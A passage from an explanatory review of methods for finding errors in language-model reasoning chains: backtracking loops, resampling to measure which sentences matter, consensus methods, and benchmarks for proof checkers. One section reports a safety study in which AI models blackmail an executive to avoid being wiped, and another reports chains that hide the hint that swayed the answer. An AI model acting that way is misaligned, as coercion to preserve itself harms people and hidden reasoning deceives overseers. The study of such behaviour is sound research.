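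1. The model writes one thought (an observation, calculation or deduction) and ends it with a marker. A program adds the thought to a numbered list and asks for the next, until the model gives an answer.
2. The model, or an outside source, judges whether the answer is right.
3. If the verdict is "wrong", the model reads its numbered thoughts and names the first faulty one.
4. The program deletes that thought and everything after it.
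5. The model continues from the thoughts that remain, and the loop returns to the second stage.

The loop ends when the answer passes verification, when the model rejects the answer but finds no faulty thought in the chain, or when the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

In one example, the model had to find integers C and D such that C/(x − 3) + D/(x + 8) = (4x − 23)/(x² + 5x − 24). Clearing the fractions gives 4x − 23 = C(x + 8) + D(x − 3), and setting x = 3 gives C = −1. The model then set x = −8, which was also sound, but miscalculated the left side as −59 instead of −55. This gave D = 59/11, which is not an integer. The model identified step 4 as the first error, went back to step 3, compared coefficients instead, and found D = 5.

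The model wrongly attributed the error to the method, which was valid, instead of to the subtraction. This did no harm, because only the step number affects what happens next, and the model isn't given its explanation when it resamples. The explanation matters much more in systems where a model revises its work in response to another model's criticism, which a later section covers.

Blaming a step after the first mistake is more harmful. In another example, particles with a Lorentz factor of 20 (a measure of how close they are to the speed of light) have a one-in-three chance of surviving until they reach a detector, and the model had to find the factor that would raise that chance to two in three. It set up an inequality backwards at step 6 and reached a wrong answer at step 10. It first blamed step 10 and restarted from step 9, but got the same wrong answer because the steps it kept still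 included the bad inequality. On the second round it blamed step 6, restarted from step 5, used the law of exponential decay and got the right answer, about 54.

### How much an oracle helps

Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Their six benchmarks cover competition mathematics (three sets), arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and graduate-level science. They used 100 problems from each benchmark except one, which has only 40.

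In the first experiment, an oracle (a checker with the answer key) told the model when its answer was wrong but not where the error was. The researchers report an improvement of 20–40% over ordinary chains. Averaged over the eight models and the five benchmarks with full results, accuracy was about 41% for ordinary chains, 49% for first attempts written one thought at a time, and 67% after correction. So about 8 points of the 26-point gain came before any correction.

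For some models, most of the improvement comes from writing the solution as separate thoughts. On AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 21% with ordinary reasoning chains, 61% on a first attempt in separate thoughts, and 72% after correction. Part of the jump from 21% to 61% may come from extra room to work, since ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, while solutions in separate thoughts could have up to 100 thoughts of up to 500 tokens each.

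The oracle also makes guessing effective on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the smallest Llama model scored 22% on its first attempt, slightly below chance, and 63% after correction. Ten random guesses would include the right option 94% of the time. On AIME, where the answer can be any of about a thousand integers, the same model's score rose only from 5% to 12%.

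A version for ordinary chains, in which the model quoted the faulty passage instead of giving a step number, raised average accuracy from 41% to 50%. That gain of 9 or 10 points is about half of what Thought-ICS gained from its own starting point. But this version also made fewer attempts, averaging 4.3 rounds on problems that took more than one, compared with 8.5 for Thought-ICS. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of numbering the thoughts.

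Samanta and colleagues say it remains unclear whether such methods correct errors or just resample in a structured way. One of their examples, a problem about a table-tennis tournament, shows why. There are twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, and everyone plays everyone else once. The left-handers win 40% more games than the right-handers, and the problem asks how many games were played. The model first tried 8 left-handers, which gives 276 games and requires the left-handers to win 161. That is impossible, because they play only 28 games among themselves and 128 against right-handers, so they can win at most 156.

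The model concluded that its equation confused games won with games played. But every game has exactly one winner, so the two totals are equal, and the second attempt used the same equation. This time the model tried 3 left-handers, found that the numbers of wins came out whole, and gave the correct answer of 36. The restart replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but the new chain doesn't justify choosing 3 over 8, which also gives whole numbers.

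### How well the models located their errors

To measure location accuracy, Samanta and colleagues had three stronger models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini) identify the first error in each chain. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases and were within one step of each other in 74%. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step chosen. They had no human labels to confirm this consensus.

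Of 18,151 diagnoses, 62.6% pointed to the first error or an earlier step, leaving only error-free steps before that point. Larger models often named the exact step where the first error occurred, while smaller models more often named a later step. For ordinary chains of thought, the figure was 41.7%, counting only the third of cases where a program could find the quoted passages in the text.

Random guessing would also produce many clean prefixes. Faulty chains averaged 12.6 steps. If first errors were spread evenly over a 12-step chain, a random guess would fall at or before the error 54% of the time. If they were spread evenly over only the first half, it would do so 29% of the time. The researchers found that errors were concentrated in the first half, so 62.6% is better than chance, but less impressive than it might seem.

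Restarts from clean prefixes led to a correct answer two to four times as often as restarts from faulty ones. But the overall gap was only 5.1 percentage points, which implies that about 7–10% of restarts from clean prefixes succeeded. Hard problems account for a large share of these restarts because they go through the most rounds. Much of the gain from the oracle must therefore come from repeated attempts.

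### When a restart beats a fresh attempt

To see how accurate a diagnosis has to be, suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others.

- A fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.
- A restart after six sound steps has four steps left to write, so it succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Let q be the probability that the diagnosis is right, and suppose that a restart after a late diagnosis always fails because the error stays in the prefix. The restart then succeeds with probability 0.66q, which is higher than 35% only if q is above 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

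The threshold is the chance that the model would get the six kept steps right if it rewrote them, so it depends on where the first error is. The diagnosis has to be right 90% of the time if only the first step is sound, because restarting then saves little, but 39% is enough if nine steps are sound. Going back too far does less harm than not going back far enough, since a restart that keeps only three of the six sound steps still succeeds 48% of the time.

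Two restarts from the same diagnosis also require only eight new steps in total, fewer than one fresh attempt. If an oracle can recognise a right answer from either restart, the threshold falls from 53% to about 40%, ignoring the computation needed for the diagnosis.

In practice, late diagnoses sometimes succeed, because the model may repair the error later or reach the right answer by luck. The threshold for a single restart falls to 6% if late diagnoses succeed half as often as correct ones, and to 38% if they succeed a quarter as often. That is the range Samanta and colleagues measured. On these assumptions, their models diagnosed errors accurately enough to make restarting worthwhile once an oracle had established that the answer was wrong.

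The assumption that steps are independent makes both strategies look better than they are, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to repeat the same mistake. Tyen and colleagues found that PaLM 2 often rewrote a faulty step exactly as before.

### When the model checks its own answers

Without an oracle, the model must also decide which answers to reopen. Samanta and colleagues tried asking it once per answer, and also tried three ways of combining the verdicts from asking it nine times. The table's figures are percentages. The last two columns give the share of right first answers that ended up wrong and the share of wrong first answers that ended up right.

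| Reopen the answer if | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single check rejects it | 68.3 | 33.1 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| any of nine checks rejects it | 94.6 | 69.1 | 21.4 | 8.1 |
| most of nine checks reject it | 70.2 | 30.1 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| all nine checks reject it | 34.7 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Every rule broke a larger share of right answers than it fixed of wrong ones. At the rates for a single check, correction improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of the first answers are right. The strictest rule has almost the same break-even point because it both fixes and breaks fewer answers.

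The loop can end in three ways, and two of them carried most of the risk of making a right answer wrong. When the final answer passed verification, the loop had made 2.5% of right answers wrong and corrected 6.4% of wrong ones. When the model rejected an answer but could find no faulty thought, those figures were 51.3% and 2.0%. When the loop ran out of rounds, they were 77.4% and 5.4%. The researchers therefore added a safeguard that returns the first answer in the last two cases.

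The safeguard prevented some large losses. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B scored 61% on its first attempt, 30% after self-correction without the safeguard, and 63% with it. But the researchers chose the rule after seeing the breakage rates on these benchmarks, so it might work less well on others.

With the safeguard, Samanta and colleagues report a larger gain for Thought-ICS than for two earlier methods on every model except the smallest. Again, most of the gain comes from the format of separate thoughts. Average accuracy across all eight models and six benchmarks was 45.6% for ordinary chains, 52.2% for first attempts written as separate thoughts and 53.5% after self-correction. Self-Refine, one of the earlier methods, has the model criticise its solution and then rewrite it from scratch, which raised accuracy from 45.6% to 46.6%. Self-correction therefore added about one point with either method,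 compared with about 18 points when Thought-ICS had an oracle.

### Noticing an error while writing

Thought-ICS looks for errors after the chain is finished. A model that could recognise a mistake as it wrote would avoid the wasted steps. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether four open models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters could do this. After each step, the models had to state their confidence in that step and in the chain so far. Claude Opus 5.5 used reference solutions to mark the first error in 2,017 faulty chains. In a check against ProcessBench, it had located 85 of 100 errors exactly and passed 97 of 100 sound solutions.

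At the first error, the models' average confidence in the chain so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of the errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. The other three models had such drops at no more than 1.6% of errors. A rule that went back whenever confidence fell that much would therefore have missed nearly all the mistakes.

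Theron then overwrote the stated confidence at the faulty step and let the model continue. Writing 10% instead of 95% raised the share of chains that recovered by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Writing 10% after a sound step reduced success by up to 22.8 points. If one model had both the largest gain and the largest loss, expressing doubt would improve results overall only when at least half the doubted steps were faulty.

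These models were small and had not been trained to produce long reasoning. Current reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait, I made a mistake" and change course. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied four small open models of this kind, which write out their working and then a separate final answer. The researchers inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the working and let the model continue.

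The three DeepSeek-R1 models rarely corrected the error in their working, doing so in fewer than 6% of cases on grade-school problems. Yet in 55–78% of cases, they gave the right final answer after their working ended with a wrong result. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its working much more often, in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on competition problems. To test whether the models were ignoring the working and solving the problem again when they wrote the answer, Phan and colleagues hid the question from them. The models still sometimes gave the right answer after wrong working.

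Recovery was much rarer when the models made the errors themselves. They corrected wrong working in their final answer on at most 1.9% of problems. This is partly because their working was seldom wrong, but they also recovered from few of the errors they did make. The model with the 1.9% figure had wrong working on 17.5% of problems, so it recovered from about one error in nine. Planted errors are probably easier to overcome because they occur in problems the model can usually solve, while its own errors tend to occur in problems it finds hard.

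Silent recovery also complicates backtracking. A checker that reads only the working would correctly flag 3 + 4 = 6, but the final answer may already be correct. Restarting then can't improve the answer and might make it wrong.

### Choosing a good first step

Another way to avoid restarting from a bad prefix is to discard it before writing the rest. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how much the final answer depends on the first step of a long chain. They sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME problems, counted everything up to the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and judged that step by having the model answer immediately after it. When this early answer was wrong, the final answer was right 40% less often on average.

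Difficulty explains part of that link, since a hard problem makes both answers more likely to be wrong. But the drop persisted when Liao and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty. In a second experiment, they tested the effect directly by giving models either a correct line of reasoning as the first step or the same text with the result changed by 1 or 10. The altered result reduced final accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

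They used this finding to save computation. A model wrote 64 openings of 512 tokens each, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them, and the model completed only the best 16. A majority vote among those 16 gave the final answer. Across four models and four benchmarks, this matched the accuracy of a vote among 64 full solutions to within about a point and used less than 30% of the tokens. Completing any 16 of the openings would save about as many tokens, so the PRM's contribution is to accuracy.

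Liao and colleagues also built a small benchmark, LaBoR, of 53 questions that each come with a flawed first step. They kept only flaws from which two DeepSeek-R1 models had failed to recover. Seven of the eight open models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower when they started from the flawed step than when they saw the question alone. With so few questions, that is a difference of two to six answers. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% and was unaffected.

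### Training on restarts

Restarts can also improve the model. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same credit or blame, so if a solution has six sound steps but fails, training makes those steps less likely too.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRPO, a method that reduces this problem. For each training problem, the model writes four fresh solutions. It then takes a failed attempt, identifies the first faulty thought and writes four new endings from just before it. Training on these endings updates the model only on the tokens after the restart point, so the shared prefix receives no credit or blame. Any difference in results between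 the endings comes from what the model wrote after that point. RRPO is the same method with the restart point chosen at random.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten benchmarks for Qwen and six for OLMo. In a separate test on programming problems, it reached the same pass rate as GRPO or RRPO two to three times faster.

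The evidence that the gains come from locating errors is mixed. On olympiad problems, the kind it trained on, Qwen scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after SRPO. SRPO raised its score on commonsense questions from 65.8% to 80.6%, but random restarts also raised it, to 77.7%. On physics questions, SRPO reached 45.5% and random restarts 39.8%, with standard deviations of about 12 points over three training runs. The OLMo results better support using the located error. Random restarts lowered its average physics score from 45.4% to 33.9%, while SRPO raised it to 54.5%.

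Samanta and colleagues also compared the trained OLMo model's diagnoses on programming problems with those of Claude Opus 4.5. About half fell at or before the step that Claude identified. When the model restarted from those points, at least one of the four new endings was correct 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the diagnosis came too late. Even late restarts therefore gave the model some correct endings to learn from. A failed restart during training only wastes computation, whereas a system in actual use that reworks a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one.

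## Resampling sentences to see which ones decide the answer

Thought-ICS relies on the model's own judgment of where a chain went wrong, but an experiment can show which sentences the answer depends on. Researchers cut the chain just before a sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and compare the answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed this method for long reasoning chains in *Thought Anchors*, their term for the most influential sentences. The repeated continuations resemble the rollouts behind Math-Shepherd's training labels, but this method doesn't require knowing the right answer.

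### Measuring influence

To measure the influence of a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues use two sets of 100 rollouts.

1. In the first set, the model continues from just after S, so every rollout contains it.
2. In the second set, the model continues from just before S, so it writes a replacement, T, and then the rest of the chain.
3. A program discards rollouts from the second set if T means much the same as S. It converts both sentences to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps T only if the similarity is below 0.8, the median in their data.
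4. The program compares the final answers in the first set with those that remain in the second.

The result is the sentence's *counterfactual importance*:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced by a different T) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) × ln(P(a) ÷ Q(a)) over all answers a, and it is zero when P and Q are identical.

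Take the cosine chain from the first section, where the false formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ) led to 28 instead of 152. Suppose that 80 of the 100 rollouts that keep the formula answer 28, and 20 recover and answer 152. When the model rewrites the step, 60 replacements restate the false formula and 40 do something else. Of those 40 rollouts, 30 answer 152 and 10 answer 28. Then:

importance = 0.75 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.20) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.70

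Without the third stage, the 60 restatements would hide most of the effect. If they led to 152 as rarely as the original did, 42 of the 100 rollouts would reach it, and the importance would be only 0.13.

The filter also reduces the sample. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes noisy when few replacements differ in meaning, for example fewer than ten. The formula also gives infinity if some answer appears without S but never with it, so a program has to adjust the counts slightly to avoid zeros.

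### Which sentences were influential

Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and a language model sorted each sentence by function.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier point had the highest importance. Calculations and recalled facts had lower importance, although they made up more than half of all sentences. A second DeepSeek model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern.

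Calculations instead matter most under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. One of the ten problems shows why the methods disagree. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considered 20. But the first 6 needs only three (110), because leading zeros don't count, so the answer is 19.

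The share of rollouts that answered 19 fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. The answer followed easily from there, because the decimal value, 419,430, lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. The older method, which forces the model to answer right after a given sentence, misses the effect of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

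Twenty chains are a small sample, and they came from problems on which the model's answer could easily vary. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used 180 maths problems, three Qwen3 models and 50 rollouts per step in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They counted a step as consequential if they could be 95% confident that it changed the chance of reaching the chain's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps met that standard with its long reasoning mode off, and the share was even lower with it on.

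Du and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt were often consequential in chains with right answers. But when the small model used its long reasoning mode, calculations were too, which doesn't fit the earlier pattern. In chains with wrong answers, the most common consequential step was the statement of the answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often makes up a wrong answer at the end.

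Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two methods based on attention, the internal mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. The first measures how much attention a sentence receives from the attention heads (components of this mechanism) that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Those sentences were again mostly plans, doubts and checks, but the attention a sentence received had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test. The second method blocks all attention to a sentence and measures how the model's predictions for later sentences change. Its correlation with resampling averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

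The researchers consider this substantial agreement, given the noise in resampling and the differences in what each method measures. The correlations suggest that the methods detect something in common, but are too weak for one method to replace another in identifying which sentence mattered in a particular chain.

### Influence is not error

As the repaired cosine chain showed, a correct step can be as influential as a wrong one. Counterfactual importance doesn't distinguish them, because KL divergence measures how much the answers change, not whether they improve. Du and colleagues add that KL divergence can rise when probability merely shifts among irrelevant wrong answers.

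Their own measure, *advantage*, is the chance of a given outcome after the step minus the chance before it, so it can be positive or negative. In the cosine example, the false formula lowers the chance of reaching 152 from 42% to 20%, so its advantage is −22 points. Calculating that requires knowing that 152 is correct. Without an answer key, researchers can only measure whether a step makes the model's eventual answer more likely.

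A decisive step may be one that catches an error. In a geometry chain from Du and colleagues, the model wrote that the coordinates of a point might be wrong. It then found a sign error, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%. A similar sentence earlier in the chain, about a possible error in the problem setup, had no effect.

An error may have no measurable influence on the answer. Later steps may never use the false statement, or the model may recover from it, as Phan and colleagues observed with planted arithmetic errors. The model may also have already settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Later steps left the probability of the answer unchanged. Stopping once the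 answer was stable shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

Even a logically necessary step can have zero advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a true-or-false expression. If the model always gets the right answer from every point in the chain, no step changes its chance of success, even though the answer depends on each part of the calculation.

One of Bogdan and colleagues' wrong chains shows that an influential sentence need not be the one that contains the error. The problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, then correctly counted 50 in the tens and 89 in the hundreds. It subtracted 98 eights from its total of 187 and got 89 instead of 90. The model then remarked that the difference seemed large. That remark made it 25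 percentage points more likely to check the hundreds place later, but the count there was already correct.

To find the errors most likely to have made an answer wrong, a reviewer could multiply a checker's estimate of the probability that a sentence is wrong by how much the answer changes when the model replaces that sentence. The table does this for the cosine chain with invented figures. It includes the first section's false remark about quadrants, which no later step uses.

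| Sentence | Chance it is wrong | Change in answer probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 568° − 360° = 208° | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.012 |
| 208° lies in the second quadrant | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| cos θ = cos(180° − θ) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.330 |
| Cosine is an even function | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

A reviewer who relied only on the checker would look at the quadrant remark first. A reviewer who relied only on influence would start with the false formula but look next at the correct subtraction. Multiplying the two scores puts the formula far ahead of everything else.

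This ranking suits someone who only wants the right answer. A teacher or a referee of a proof also needs to know about the quadrant remark, so for them the steps should be ranked by the checker's estimate first. The ranking would need testing on chains with labelled errors, because mistakes in either number carry over to the product.

### Did the stated reason cause the outcome?

When a model explains a decision, how much each sentence influenced that decision matters in itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario from earlier safety research, in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and will have the assistant wiped at 5 p.m. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive, and their reasoning may include statements that their own survival comes before ethics.

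A reader who sees such a statement followed by blackmail can't tell whether the statement led to the blackmail. The model might have blackmailed the executive anyway and mentioned survival only in passing. One chain is just one sample of what the model could have written, so we need to measure how often it chooses blackmail when the statement is absent.

Replacing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can state it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing, and called the number of attempts the idea's *resilience*. They then recalculated counterfactual importance using only rollouts in which nothing similar appeared after the point where resampling began.

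They applied this to 20 blackmail chains from each of four open reasoning models, with 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome (an importance of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

The result for plans follows partly from the method, because rollouts in which the model never writes anything like a plan to threaten the executive will naturally end in a threat less often. The same selection could make survival statements look important even if they only tended to accompany blackmail. Yet their importance was close to zero, which strengthens the case that they weren't driving the decision.

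Macar and colleagues tested written statements about self-preservation in a few specific scenarios, and they don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part. A motive could affect a model's choices without appearing in its chain of thought.

Their experiment with hints shows how that can happen. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions where the note swayed the model, they selected a chain that gave the professor's answer without mentioning the note. They copied the opening of each chain into a prompt without the note and had the model finish the chain.

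The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often when it had seen the hint. A checker looking for one false step might find nothing to flag in such a chain, because the bias lies in many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider.

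Du and colleagues got a result that at first seems inconsistent with this when they asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge people's conduct in 100 short anecdotes. Without a hint, 58% of its reasoning chains contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when it was given a hint in favour of one verdict. In one example, from the first sentence on, the model was nearly certain to give the suggested verdict.

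The difference probably comes from whether the hint stayed in the prompt during resampling. Du and colleagues kept it there, so it could settle the answer before the reasoning began. Macar and colleagues removed it, so it could affect the answer only through the copied sentences. A chain can therefore be biased enough to sway a model that wasn't given the hint, but have little effect on the answer of the model that wrote it.

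### Using the branches

Resampling also produces alternatives to the original chain, some of which may be better. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing even a single token with another likely one can greatly change the outcome. For example, a story will go differently if Billy wakes up in a spaceship instead of a hotel. Most swaps between likely tokens should change only the wording, so a search for alternatives would concentrate on the few tokens where a swap changes the outcome.

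An inserted sentence is more likely to affect the result if the model could have written it itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the blackmail chains. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences resampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

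The immediate effects differed less. Handwritten sentences led to a change of plan in the nearby text 64.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for resampled ones. The handwritten ones more often had no visible effect (24.5% against 11.4%). This suggests a model may start to follow an outside suggestion and then return to its original plan. Restricting the search to the model's own alternatives avoids this problem, but excludes any idea the model wouldn't produce.

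*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, a four-stage system that combines several complete chains instead of branching from one.

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program finds the key terms that recur across them and scores each step by how many of those terms it contains. It deletes steps that score more than one standard deviation below average.
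3. A language model turns each remaining chain into a graph, with steps as points and logical connections as arrows. The program merges the graphs and keeps connections found in at least 30% of the chains.
4. The model writes a new chain one step at a time, following the order of the merged graph.

On 500 problems from OlympiadBench, CRAFT with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.0% for choosing the best of several solutions and 65.3% for majority voting. With o4-mini, CRAFT scored 73.2% and majority voting scored 68.0%.

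Most of the improvement came from writing the new chain. When Ling and colleagues removed parts of the system, GPT-5.4-nano scored 48.7% without CRAFT, 52.3% with everything except that final step, and 73.3% with the full system. They checked the new chains for grammar and repetition, which doesn't show whether the deleted steps were wrong.

The deletion rule is also a poor error detector in principle. Because the cutoff is relative to the average, some steps will nearly always fall below it. If the scores were normally distributed, the program would delete about 16% of the steps even if every chain were sound. The rule also compares words, so it may delete a correct step that uses unusual terms and keep a false one that uses the usual terms. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises valid paraphrases and works less well on symbolic mathematics.

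### When every chain makes the same mistake

Consensus helps when chains go wrong in different ways. Suppose a model writes five chains for the earlier problem of finding the smallest sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. If each chain has an independent 30% chance of overlooking the word "distinct", at least three will overlook it about 16% of the time, so the majority is more reliable than a single chain. If that chance is 80%, the majority will be wrong about 94% of the time.

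CRAFT can keep a connection that appears in only a minority of the chains. With five chains, two are enough. At a 30% error rate, CRAFT keeps a mistaken connection 47% of the time, though it may also keep the correct one.

Ling and colleagues recognise that consensus can amplify a shared error, and say that using more chains reduces the risk. Whether it does depends on how common the error is. With a 30% threshold, adding chains will tend to remove a mistake that appears in 10% of them, but will make a mistake that appears in half of them more likely to remain.

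Resampling a single chain can also miss an error that the model makes repeatedly. If every replacement contains the same misreading, the filter for meaning leaves nothing to compare. If the misreading returns a few sentences later, the answers stay the same and the original mistake appears to have no influence. Low influence is therefore not evidence that a step is sound, and finding a repeated error requires a checker that doesn't make it too.

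### Cost and cheaper estimates

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, estimates that resampling takes hundreds of rollouts per prompt. Long chains can take far more. The rollouts that keep one sentence can also serve as the rollouts that replace the next, so 100 per sentence is enough, but a chain of 144 sentences still needs about 14,400. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, so if a typical rollout is half that long, analysing one chain takes about 30 million tokens.

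A reviewer can reduce the number of rollouts by running an ordinary checker first and resampling only the sentences it flags. Ten flagged sentences would need at most 2,000 rollouts. The AttriCoT method from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* needs no rollouts. It estimates influence from the probabilities the model assigns to text already in the chain, and the number of passes through the model grows in proportion to the number of steps.

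Asking a language model to pick out the influential steps by reading them would take even less compute, but it works poorly. Du and colleagues tested four Qwen models as judges and then trained the same models for the task. In chains with wrong answers, 55–60% of the steps that the better trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with only 8–16% in chains with right answers. Even the higher figures may partly reflect how easy it is to recognise a statement of the final answer.

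A probe may do better. It is a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes can predict resampling-based importance with a tiny fraction of the compute.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect a different kind of importance. They removed steps from correct chains for as long as the model could still reach the right answer, and labeled the steps they had to keep as important. Probes distinguished these from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy, in a test with equal numbers of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the text, reached at most 60%.

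That comparison favours the probes, because they had labelled examples to learn from and Gemini had none. But Gemini also did badly when Nikankin and colleagues used it to order the steps they would try removing. They got shorter chains with a random order than with Gemini's order, for all five models and both sets of problems.

An accuracy of 80% is less useful when influential steps are rare. If 2% of steps were consequential, as Du and colleagues use the term, and a probe caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 20% of the others, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. The probe could still narrow down which sentences to resample. Resampling only the flagged sentences, about a fifth of the chain, would cut the number of rollouts by more than half but would miss one consequential step in five.

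## Judging proofs written by frontier models, in Hard2Verify and VerifierBench

Resampling shows which sentences change the final answer, but most proofs have no short answer to compare, so a checker has to decide whether each step follows. This is hardest when a strong model wrote the proof, because its mistakes are surrounded by fluent and mostly correct mathematics.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test checkers on such proofs. They took 80 problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions without web search or code. The researchers removed badly structured solutions and kept 200, containing 1,860 steps. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, had the official solutions and labelled every step, and reviewers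 checked the labels in three rounds. The work took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

The researchers tested 29 checkers on three tasks: labelling every step, judging the whole solution, and naming the first error. For the second task, they counted a solution as rejected if the checker flagged any step. The table gives balanced F1 for six of the checkers.

| Checker | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
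|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. That is still better than chance, though not good enough to rely on. Pandit and colleagues describe it as worse than random guessing, which they set at 50, but 50 is the score for a coin flip between two verdicts. A checker that picks one of nine steps at random will rarely pick the right one.

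Weak checkers fail by accepting nearly every step. On the first-error task, Llama's balanced accuracy and balanced F1 imply that it located about 1% of the errors and accepted about 98% of the sound solutions. When judging single steps, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% of the sound ones but caught only 44% of the faulty ones. From the strongest checker to the weakest, the share of faulty steps caught falls almost to zero as the share of sound steps accepted rises towards 100%.

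Pandit and colleagues examined errors that one open checker, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, had accepted as correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof about a real number into cases but considered only numbers with an odd whole part and a fractional part of at least 2/3. It left out, for example, numbers with an even whole part and a fractional part below 1/3. Catching such errors requires identifying what the proof omits, which is harder than spotting a false calculation.

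The wording of the task also affects scores. When the researchers asked for a label on every step and took the first flagged step as the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered Seed-OSS's score from 45.2 to 33.6.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

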